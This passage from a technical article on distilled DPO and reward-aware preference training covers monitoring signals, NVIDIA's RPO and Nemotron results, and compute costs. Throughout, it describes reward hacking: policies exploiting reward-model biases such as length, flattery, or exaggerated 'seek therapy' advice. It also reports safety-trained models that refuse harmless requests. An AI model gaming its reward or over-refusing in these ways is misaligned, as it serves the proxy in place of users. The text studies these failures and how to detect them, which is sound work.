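The length experiment does involve a systematic bias, but an oracle can only detect departures from its own preferences, and this one favored long summaries. If d-DPO did well in the 80% set partly by writing longer summaries, the oracle would have scored that as an improvement, whether or not people would agree.

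The results above compare trained policies only by the oracle's or a judge's evaluations, so they don't show reward hacking directly. Observing it would require tracking both the distilled reward model's score and the oracle's during training, as Gao and colleagues did for RLHF. Iterative DPO's collapse at 45% noise looks like reward hacking, but it's hard to be sure without the reward model's scores.

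Researchers could also adapt the planted-phrase test for reward models to test the policy. They would add a sycophantic opening to most of the preferred responses, train a reward model on them, distil it into the policy, and count how often the policy uses the phrase.

There also appears to be no published test, as of December 2026, of d-DPO or e-DPO on adversarial prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, provide the nearest evidence. They trained models from eight families on safety preferences and attacked them with four sets of malicious requests. Models trained with DPO or SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, resisted the attacks well but refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. Models trained with IPO refused few harmless requests but became only slightly safer.

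Attack success rates can also be misleading. With β = 0.01, the quality of DPO's answers collapsed, and Cherednichenko and Klypa no longer considered its attack rate informative, since a model that writes broken text gives no useful help with harmful requests either. A test of distillation would therefore also have to measure refusals and answer quality. IPO may have changed so little partly because its target is fixed, although the baselines ran with default settings. Targets from a reward model might do better, provided that its scores separate dangerous requests from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

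## Monitoring a run for reward hacking

Developers working with real preferences don't have the oracle that measured each policy's quality in the previous section's experiments, and DPO's own loss and ranking accuracy are poor indicators of quality. Developers who already have a reward model can pause training every few hundred steps, sample responses to a few hundred prompts and score them with it, although Barla and colleagues consider it impossible to monitor the quality of generated text during DPO training.

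As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this kind of monitoring on distilled DPO. The healthy and unhealthy curves described below therefore follow from the losses or come from experiments with DPO and RLHF.

### Signals to plot

The simplest signal is the reward model's score on fresh samples. The absolute score is meaningless, so developers average r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) over held-out prompts, where y is sampled from the current policy and y₀ from the reference. In a healthy run, this gain rises quickly and then flattens as the policy nears its finite targets. If the gain falls, the policy is producing text that scores poorly even under the reward model it is trained on.

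A high score can be a bad sign too. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) compared its policy's scores with those of the responses in the preference data. The policy's scores stayed within the usual range on helpfulness prompts, but on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers they reached the upper tail, where the reward model had seen few examples. Many policies from that stage of the project answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as to seek therapy. An average over all prompts can hide unusually high scores on one type, so it's worth plotting each type separately.

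The gap between the explicit and implicit margins, m − z, shows whether distillation is working (with RPO's loss, ηm replaces m). Its root-mean-square value starts at the typical size of m, because z is initially zero, and should fall on both training and held-out pairs. If it starts rising on held-out pairs while still falling on training pairs, the policy is memorizing its targets.

Pairing a fresh sample with a training response to the same prompt reveals more. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 0 and 0, the policy that gives the third response 99.9% of the time has no gap on the training pair. But a fresh sample will almost certainly be the third response, and between the first and third responses the explicit margin is 2 while the implicit margin is −7.7. A large gap on fresh pairs with a small one on training pairs therefore suggests drift. Neither check can detect errors in the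 reward model, because a policy that matches a bad reward exactly has no gap.

Response length needs only a token counter. It may grow for a while but should then settle. Rafailov and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which DPO policies kept writing longer answers after their win rates had stopped improving. To turn their length regression into a running signal, developers fit

log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) = γ|y| + ε

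to fresh samples, where |y| is the response length, and record the share of the variation that length explains. An explicit reward adds a useful comparison. At the distillation optimum, the implicit and explicit rewards for a prompt differ only by a constant, so both should rise with length at the same rate. If the implicit reward rises faster, the policy is exaggerating the reward model's preference for length. If the rates agree and both are steep, the reward model itself may be biased. Other biases need their own counters, for example one for flattering openings, and a bias that nobody suspects will go uncounted.

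The KL divergence from the reference is the average of log(π/π₀) over fresh samples. With finite targets it should level off, whereas in DPO runs with small β it kept growing after win rates had peaked. Longer responses raise it, so developers should also plot it per token. Bai and colleagues found that the reward in their RLHF runs rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. A bend in that line suggests that further drift is adding less reward. But KL measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference, not whether it has improved or got worse.

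The forward KL responds more strongly when the policy abandons good responses. Rafailov and colleagues note that averaging −log(π/π₀) over the preferred responses approximates it without sampling, if the reference was fine-tuned on those responses. How far it can safely rise seems to depend on the task. In their summarization runs, a moderate rise in the forward KL accompanied better summaries. But *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations and found that a positive implicit reward on preferred responses, meaning the policy makes them more likely than the reference does, was a better guide to good checkpoints than margin or accuracy. The tasks may differ because a tool call may have only one correct form, so making it less likely does more harm than making one of many good summaries less likely.

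Developers who train an ensemble can also track how much its members disagree. For each fresh sample, they compute r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) under every member and take the standard deviation across members. The same calculation on two reference samples gives a baseline. In a healthy run, the standard deviation stays near this baseline. It climbs if the policy reaches text on which the members extrapolate differently, but errors that all members share do not raise it. With e-DPO, developers can also log which member's margins the policy matches best, as Fisch and colleagues did throughout training. A steady shift towards one member would suggest that the policy is adopting that member's bias.

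### Warnings from a single reward model

Two recent methods look for similar trouble without an ensemble. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how much the weights of the reward head would have to change before a response moved from above to below the average score of the samples for its prompt, or the reverse. For two responses, this distance is

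|m| / ‖h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂)‖

where h is the hidden representation, as before. A small value marks a ranking that a slightly different head would reverse. Ono and colleagues use the distance to give unreliable samples less weight in reinforcement learning, which produced the best win rates in most of their tests. A distillation run could simply log it. It won't reveal an error built into h, which every nearby head would repeat.

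Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead look for unusual responses. They train the reward model with an information bottleneck, a penalty that strips its internal representation s of details that don't help predict preferences. From the starting model's responses they estimate a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and for each fresh response they compute

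D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

If the representations are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so a developer can mark a response as an outlier when its D² is above the distribution's 99th percentile. A policy that still writes like the starting model should produce about 1% outliers. In reinforcement learning runs on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply in the runs that went wrong. Responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked, because they were overcautious, off-target or repetitive, were consistently among the outliers.

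Miao and colleagues also use the signal for early stopping. It doesn't work with an ordinary reward model, where outliers were more scattered and did not reliably indicate hacking. To use it, developers would have to train the specialized reward model from the start.

### Why the target cannot certify the result

Suppose the target reward model's score is r = r* + e, where r* is the true quality of a response and e is the model's error. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference r* − r the proxy gap. Between the reference and the current policy,

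gain in r = gain in r* + change in the average of e

If the training target overrates flattery, a policy that becomes more flattering will score higher even if its answers are no better. A high score from the target therefore shows only that the optimization worked.

A second reward model with score r′ = r* + e′ can help detect reward hacking. If both models use the same scale, subtracting the second model's gain from the target's cancels the change in true quality and leaves the change in e minus the change in e′. If this difference widens, the policy is moving towards responses that one model overrates relative to the other. Errors common to both models also cancel, so the second model is useful only to the extent that its errors differ from the target's.

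### NVIDIA's ablation

Sun and colleagues, at NVIDIA, measured how badly a learned target can mislead training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and treated the scores from Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a 340-billion-parameter reward model, as the ground truth. The fine-tuned model generated several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they used the response that Nemotron scored highest as the preferred response and a random one as the rejected response.

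Some online runs used the judge's scores as the reward. Others used a new reward model, which the researchers initialized from the fine-tuned model and trained on the preference dataset. The table shows how often the judge scored the trained policy's response above the starting model's, on 1,024 held-out chat prompts and the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. KTO is a method that needs only a good or bad mark for each response.

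| Training | Reward or labels from | 8B, chat | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, chat | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Judge | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| Offline SimPO | Judge | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| Offline KTO | Judge | 65.8% | 62.8% | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| Offline RPO, KL loss, 2 responses | Judge | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Offline RPO, KL loss, 4 responses | Judge | 70.2% | 72.3% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
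| Offline RPO, squared loss, 2 responses | Judge | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |
| Offline RPO, squared loss, 4 responses | Judge | 60.1% | 63.8% | 76.1% | 73.4% |
| Online RPO, KL loss | Judge | 78.6% | 77.9% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| Online RPO, squared loss (RLOO) | Judge | 77.9% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 76.1% |
| Online RPO, KL loss | Learned model | 57.3% | 58.5% | 52.9% | 52.2% |
| Online RPO, squared loss (RLOO) | Learned model | 57.3% | 56.7% | 52.6% | 53.8% |

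The 8B figures are averages over three runs, most with a 95% interval of less than two points either way. Each 70B figure comes from a single run.

Online training was the best method when it used the judge's scores, but the worst when it used a reward learned from the preferences. Offline DPO, trained on the same preferences, scored 13 points higher than the latter at 8B and almost 29 points higher at 70B. Sun and colleagues' plots show the learned reward rising throughout training while the judge's score fell.

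The table even makes the learned-reward runs look better than they should, because the settings and checkpoint for every method were chosen using the judge's scores on separate validation prompts. A developer who watched only the learned reward would have kept training past the chosen checkpoint.

In the offline rows, the squared loss with two responses is d-DPO's distillation loss. It trailed DPO by 7 points at 8B and almost 10 at 70B, even though it used the judge's exact scores. The KL loss roughly tied with DPO at 8B. The judge never contradicted itself, so these labels contained no noise for soft targets to smooth out.

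### What the ablation implies for offline distillation

All the offline RPO runs used the judge's own scores, so the ablation didn't test offline training on a learned reward, which is what distilled DPO does in practice. The collapse of the online runs therefore doesn't show that distilled DPO would collapse too.

Distilled DPO may be less prone to reward hacking than online training. In online training, the policy samples responses, the reward model overrates some of them, and the update makes similar ones more common in the next batch. An offline policy never searches for high-scoring responses in this way. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that over-optimization in DPO is a different problem because no reward model scores responses that the policy has explored. Distilled DPO does use a reward model, but only on a fixed set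 of responses, which usually resemble those the reward model was trained on.

A fixed dataset mainly protects against reward model errors on strange text that an online policy would discover. A policy can still learn to exploit an error without searching for it if the overrated trait is already common in the pairs. Suppose 5% of the reference model's responses are flattering and the reward model overrates them by 1 point. At β = 0.1, exact distillation multiplies the odds of flattery by about 22,000, which raises its share from 5% to 99.9%. A short run would stop well before that but still move in the same direction.

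Regenerating the data in rounds brings back some of the search. Sun and colleagues argue that fewer than ten offline rounds are much less likely to produce reward hacking than fully online training. Over three rounds, their 70B policy's win rate on chat prompts rose from 75.9% to 85.2% to 90.3%, about the same as after three online rounds. But the judge scored the data in every round, so there was no learned reward to exploit. In the noisy-label experiment on Pythia models, iterative DPO with a learned reward collapsed within three rounds.

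### A separate judge and a stopping rule

The safest practice is to keep a separate judge, trained on different comparisons from the target, and use it only for evaluation and deciding when to stop training. It shouldn't supply labels or margins, or join the ensemble, because the policy would then learn its errors.

Bai and colleagues tested this separation by splitting their comparison data in half and training reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on each half. They trained policies against models from one half and scored them with models from the other. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but later the held-out score fell behind the training score in every case, though larger reward models were more robust.

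They warn that the two halves may still produce models that share weaknesses. A judge built on a different pretrained network should share fewer of them, and occasional human comparisons can reveal some of those that remain. In their online runs, crowdworkers' ratings did not match the reward models' predictions. Judging also gets harder as the policy improves. One of their reward models picked the preferred response in 74% of pairs from the original data, but only 67% of pairs written by the later policies.

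Before training any policy, developers can compare the target and the judge by sampling N responses to a prompt, picking the one the target scores highest, and checking its score under the judge. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports such a test with pairs of reward models fitted to separate data. The two scores diverged only at large N on HH-RLHF, but on SHP, another preference dataset, a clear gap appeared at about N = 4. Picking the best of four responses shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of at most 0.64, so a target that diverges from the judge this early is a poor choice for distillation.

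Developers need to decide when a falling judge's score should end a run. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops after two consecutive falls and keeps the best checkpoint. In simulated RLHF runs, this rule caught 99% of the hacking runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were hacking. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of the hacking runs. Waiting for four falls caught almost none, because quality peaked 55% to 75% of the way through a run, leaving few evaluations.

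These results come from a simulator in which hacking runs always peak and then decline, and DPO runs never hack. Real scores may also level off. If they then vary only by independent noise, any three successive evaluations have a one in six chance of showing two falls. The total fall should therefore also be clearly larger than the measurement error.

The following invented log describes a d-DPO run evaluated every 200 steps. Both gains are in standard deviations of the respective model's scores on reference responses, and the standard error of a difference between two checkpoints is 0.04.

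| Step | Target's gain | Judge's gain | KL | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 4 | 186 |
| 400 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 9 | 195 |
| 600 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 15 | 214 |
| 800 | 1.04 | 0.58 | 23 | 243 |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | 0.47 | 32 | 281 |

The developer should stop at step 1,000 and go back to the checkpoint from step 600. The judge's score has fallen twice in a row, by 0.19 in total, which is almost five standard errors. The target's score alone would give no reason to stop, because it is still rising.

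The gap between the two gains was already widening at step 400, but the judge's score was still improving, so the gap alone was no reason to stop. From step 400 to step 600, the judge's gain rose by only 0.05, little more than one standard error. The step-400 checkpoint is therefore nearly as good, with shorter responses and less drift, and would be a sensible choice if the developer suspects a length bias. Responses grew by 31% between steps 600 and 1,000, so padding is the first thing to check.

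Picking the highest of several noisy scores also makes the chosen checkpoint look slightly better than it is. The final comparison should use new prompts and, if possible, human judges.

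## Counting the added cost and complexity

A run monitored with a separate judge involves three trained models: the policy, the target reward model and the judge. DPO requires only the policy, although a judge would help there too. Fisch and colleagues argue that distillation leaves policy training "nearly identical to standard DPO". That is fair about policy training, but simplicity also depends on how many models developers train, how much text they generate, how many settings they tune and how much compute the deployed model uses per answer.

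### What each method needs

The table assumes that PEPO has three members and that online RLHF uses PPO, which also trains a value network to predict the reward of unfinished responses.

| Method | Models trained | In memory during policy training | Text generated for training | Main settings | Models run per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Policy, reference | None | β | 1 |
| d-DPO | Policy, 1 reward model | Policy, reference | None | β, reward-model training | 1 |
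| e-DPO | Policy, 5 reward models | Policy, reference | None, or one set of reference samples | β, γ, reward-model training, how the members differ | 1 |
| PEPO | 3 sets of added weights | One frozen network, added weights | None | β, λ, number of members | 3 |
| Iterative DPO | Policy, 1 reward model | Policy, reference | Several responses per prompt | β, reward-model training, rounds, samples per prompt | 1 |
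| Online RLHF | Policy, reward model, value network | Policy, reference, reward model, value network | New responses at every step | β, reward-model training, sampling, reinforcement learning | 1 |

Under d-DPO and e-DPO, the reward models are no longer in memory when policy training starts. The reference model doesn't have to be either. Barla and colleagues computed its log-probabilities for all the training responses in advance and stored them, so only the policy had to run during training. This works for any method with a fixed dataset, but not for online training, where the responses don't exist beforehand.

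Generating text during training also requires more software. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes a family of Hebrew language models, used one engine for training and another for generation when it ran GRPO. GRPO is an online method that compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no value network. Each step produced 32 responses to each of 64 prompts. The 24-billion-parameter model's reward began to level off after 250 steps, or about 512,000 responses.

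The settings column probably understates the work that a reward model adds. Developers have to choose its learning rate, batch size and stopping point, but they also have to check its calibration and look for biases, and GPU hours don't measure any of this work.

### Why scoring costs less than generating

A reward model can score a whole response in one pass because all the tokens already exist. A language model needs one pass per token to generate a response, since each token depends on the ones before it. A 200-token response therefore takes 200 sequential passes, and each pass reads the model's weights from memory again.

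Distillation also computes each score only once, in parallel, and stores one number per response. The scores for the 30,000 pairs in each of Fisch and colleagues' summarization datasets would take up less than a megabyte.

This advantage depends on the size of the reward model. By a common rule of thumb, a training step takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass. If the two models are the same size, scoring a pair once therefore takes about a third as much computation as training on it once. If the reward model has 25 times as many parameters as the policy, scoring takes about eight times as much computation as one pass of policy training.

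### Measured training times

Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on their 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policies, using four A6000 GPUs.

| Method | Hours | Relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| d-DPO | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| DP3O | 1.55 | 1.68 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 2.67 | 2.90 |

Distillation took about two thirds longer than DPO. DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO, and about half as long on Mistral-7B. The loss itself adds almost no time. Label-smoothed DPO and robust DPO, which need no reward model, both took 0.91 hours. Iterative DPO divided its 4,700 prompts among three rounds and sampled eight responses to each prompt, about 38,000 in all.

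These are single timings of short runs, without a breakdown by stage, so the following estimates are rough. The reward model accounts for about 0.62 hours of d-DPO's total. If scoring takes a quarter of that, as the rule of thumb suggests, a developer who already has a suitable reward model of the same size could run d-DPO in about 1.1 hours, which is 17% longer than DPO takes. Iterative DPO would save the same training time and take about 2.2 hours.

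Tuning also reduces the added time per run, because d-DPO policies trained with different values of β can use the same stored scores. Fisch and colleagues tried seven values. At the Pythia timings, seven DPO runs would take 6.4 hours and seven d-DPO runs about 7.1, or 10% more. Iterative DPO benefits much less, because each setting produces a different policy after the first round and needs its own samples from then on.

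Training an ensemble of five reward models at 0.62 hours each would bring the total to about 4 hours, 50% longer than iterative DPO. Fisch and colleagues trained their reward models on 3,000 batches of 64 pairs and their policies on 10,000 batches of 16. Each reward model processed 192,000 pairs, counting repeats, and each policy 160,000. With five reward models, most of the computation in e-DPO goes into preparing the target. Developers with enough GPUs can train the reward models at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total GPU time.

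Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the extra model as a limitation. They suggest training only a small set of added weights, or fitting a lightweight reward model to precomputed text embeddings. There appear to be no published timings of either option in this setting. A weaker reward model would also give the policy worse targets.

PEPO moves the added computation from training to generation. Its added weights are only 0.5% to 1.5% of the network's parameters, so several members fit in little more memory than one. With four members on four GPUs, Barla and colleagues cut the time per epoch on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 3.61 to 0.90 hours. Total GPU time stayed at 3.6 hours because each member trained on a quarter of the data. But the model needs extra passes every time it generates text, and with many users these would soon take more computation than training five reward models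 once.

### Nemotron-4 340B

NVIDIA used reward-aware training at a much larger scale. According to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, then ran DPO on 160,000 preference pairs and three rounds of RPO on a set of 300,000.

Most of the pairs were synthetic. Several intermediate models generated the responses, and where no correct answer or automatic check existed, a judge ranked them. NVIDIA first used a language model as the judge, then switched to its own reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which was 87% accurate on hard-to-distinguish chat pairs, compared with 54% for the language model. NVIDIA trained the reward model on only about 10,000 human-annotated examples. It predicts five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, and combines them into one score.

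NVIDIA already had a reward model, and had used it to score many of the responses, before it chose the loss. For those pairs, DPO would have kept the ranking and discarded the size of the gap between the scores. Distillation adds the least computation in this case, since the scores are a by-product of building the dataset. Storing the scores also matters more at this scale, because a policy, a reference and a reward model of 340 billion parameters each would together put more than a trillion parameters in memory.

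NVIDIA added RPO because some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the preferred ones, while others were far worse. DPO pushes the model away from both kinds, which the company says leads to overfitting and to needlessly "unlearning" good responses. During DPO training, the company had seen the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses fall together, and gains on one benchmark often came with losses on another. It tried to limit this by adding a small supervised loss on the preferred responses, which it kept at a lower weight during RPO.

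| Benchmark | After DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. It's hard to say how much of it was due to the RPO loss, because RPO also used nearly twice as many pairs as DPO, with a looser quality filter, and NVIDIA gives no results for a further DPO run on the same data. Each round also used the previous checkpoint as its reference, so the policy could drift further than in a single run.

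### What later recipes use

NVIDIA was still using RPO in 2025, alongside DPO. *Nemotron-H* (2025) compared a standard Transformer with a hybrid that mixes in Mamba layers, a recurrent alternative to attention. The researchers tried both RPO and DPO on each 8-billion-parameter model and kept the best result. Three rounds of offline RPO produced the best Transformer, and two rounds of iterative DPO produced the best hybrid. This is weak evidence for either loss, since the better one changed with the architecture.

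*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) used offline RPO for two rounds on its smallest model, with responses sampled from that model. It also used online RPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Two rounds of this raised the score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, from 69.1 to 88.1. The online version uses the same loss but no fixed dataset, so it loses most of the savings described above.

The online run set β to 0.00001 and the reward scale η to 3. At those values, a reward margin of 2 corresponds to a target shift of 600,000 in the log-odds between two responses. No run of 500 steps per round will approach that target, so the reward scores could only affect how strongly each pair influenced the policy updates.

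NVIDIA's later recipes rely on online reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO on many tasks, then RLHF with a generative reward model. This is a language model that reasons in writing before it scores a response. The paper cites earlier findings that such models generalize better than Bradley-Terry reward models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all the reinforcement learning tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in stages.

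Generative reward models undo part of the cost argument because they score responses by generating text, though NVIDIA evidently considers the extra computation worthwhile. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has a judge with 235 billion parameters compare every pair of responses to a prompt, which would take 120 written comparisons for 16 responses. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) instead compares each response with one fixed answer from another model, which would take only 16 comparisons. It also penalizes the judge for long reasoning so that training runs faster.

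Offline preference training is still used, but in a smaller role. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) trains a model that also handles images, video and audio, and starts its reinforcement learning phase with a mixture of DPO and a second loss that classifies single responses as good or bad. The labels record whether an answer was correct, so there are no reward margins to distil.

Outside NVIDIA, the Swiss open model described in *Apertus* (2025) used an offline method that is close to distillation. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) samples responses from the reference, scores them, and replaces each reward with its quantile u, the share of reference responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Under the reference policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the partition function that DPO has to cancel becomes a simple integral:

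Z = ∫ e^(u/β) du = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

Once Z is known, each response has its own target, β log(π/π₀) = u − β log Z, and training needs no pairs. At β = 0.1, the best response to a prompt should become about 10 times as likely as under the reference model, and the median one about one-fifteenth as likely. Separate targets can also fix the total probability of paired responses, which the margins between them leave undetermined, as the three-response example showed. This method requires a set of scored reference samples for each prompt, which developers can generate once.

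The Apertus team adopted QRPO because it matched DPO on their 8-billion-parameter model and beat it on the 70-billion-parameter one. The next version went back to DPO, with a DPO stage after reinforcement learning (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

*Llama-Nemotron*, from May 2025, is the last of these recipes to use reward-aware DPO. NVIDIA's stated reasons for its newer approach concern reward model quality and stability across tasks, so they don't show that RPO's loss failed. Developers could still have a generative reward model score a fixed dataset and distil the result, so that the model would generate its reasoning only once.

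### Adding the loss to a training library

The same framework can run both ordinary preference training and online reinforcement learning. *Dicta-LM 3.0* used NVIDIA's NeMo-RL for GRPO and apparently for DPO as well. Developers choosing a reward-aware loss should check its formula rather than its name, because an option called "RPO" might be NVIDIA's loss or DPO+SFT.

If a library lacks the loss, adding it is a small job. Label-smoothed DPO minimizes

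−(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z)

with one ε for the whole dataset. Setting ε to 1 − q for each pair, where q is the reward model's probability that the labelled winner is better, turns this into RPO's KL loss. Setting it to (1 − α)(1 − q) gives DP3O. Similarly, replacing IPO's constant target with the stored margin m gives d-DPO, up to the scaling of β. The data loader has to carry one extra number per pair, and it must keep that number's sign correct if it ever swaps the two responses.
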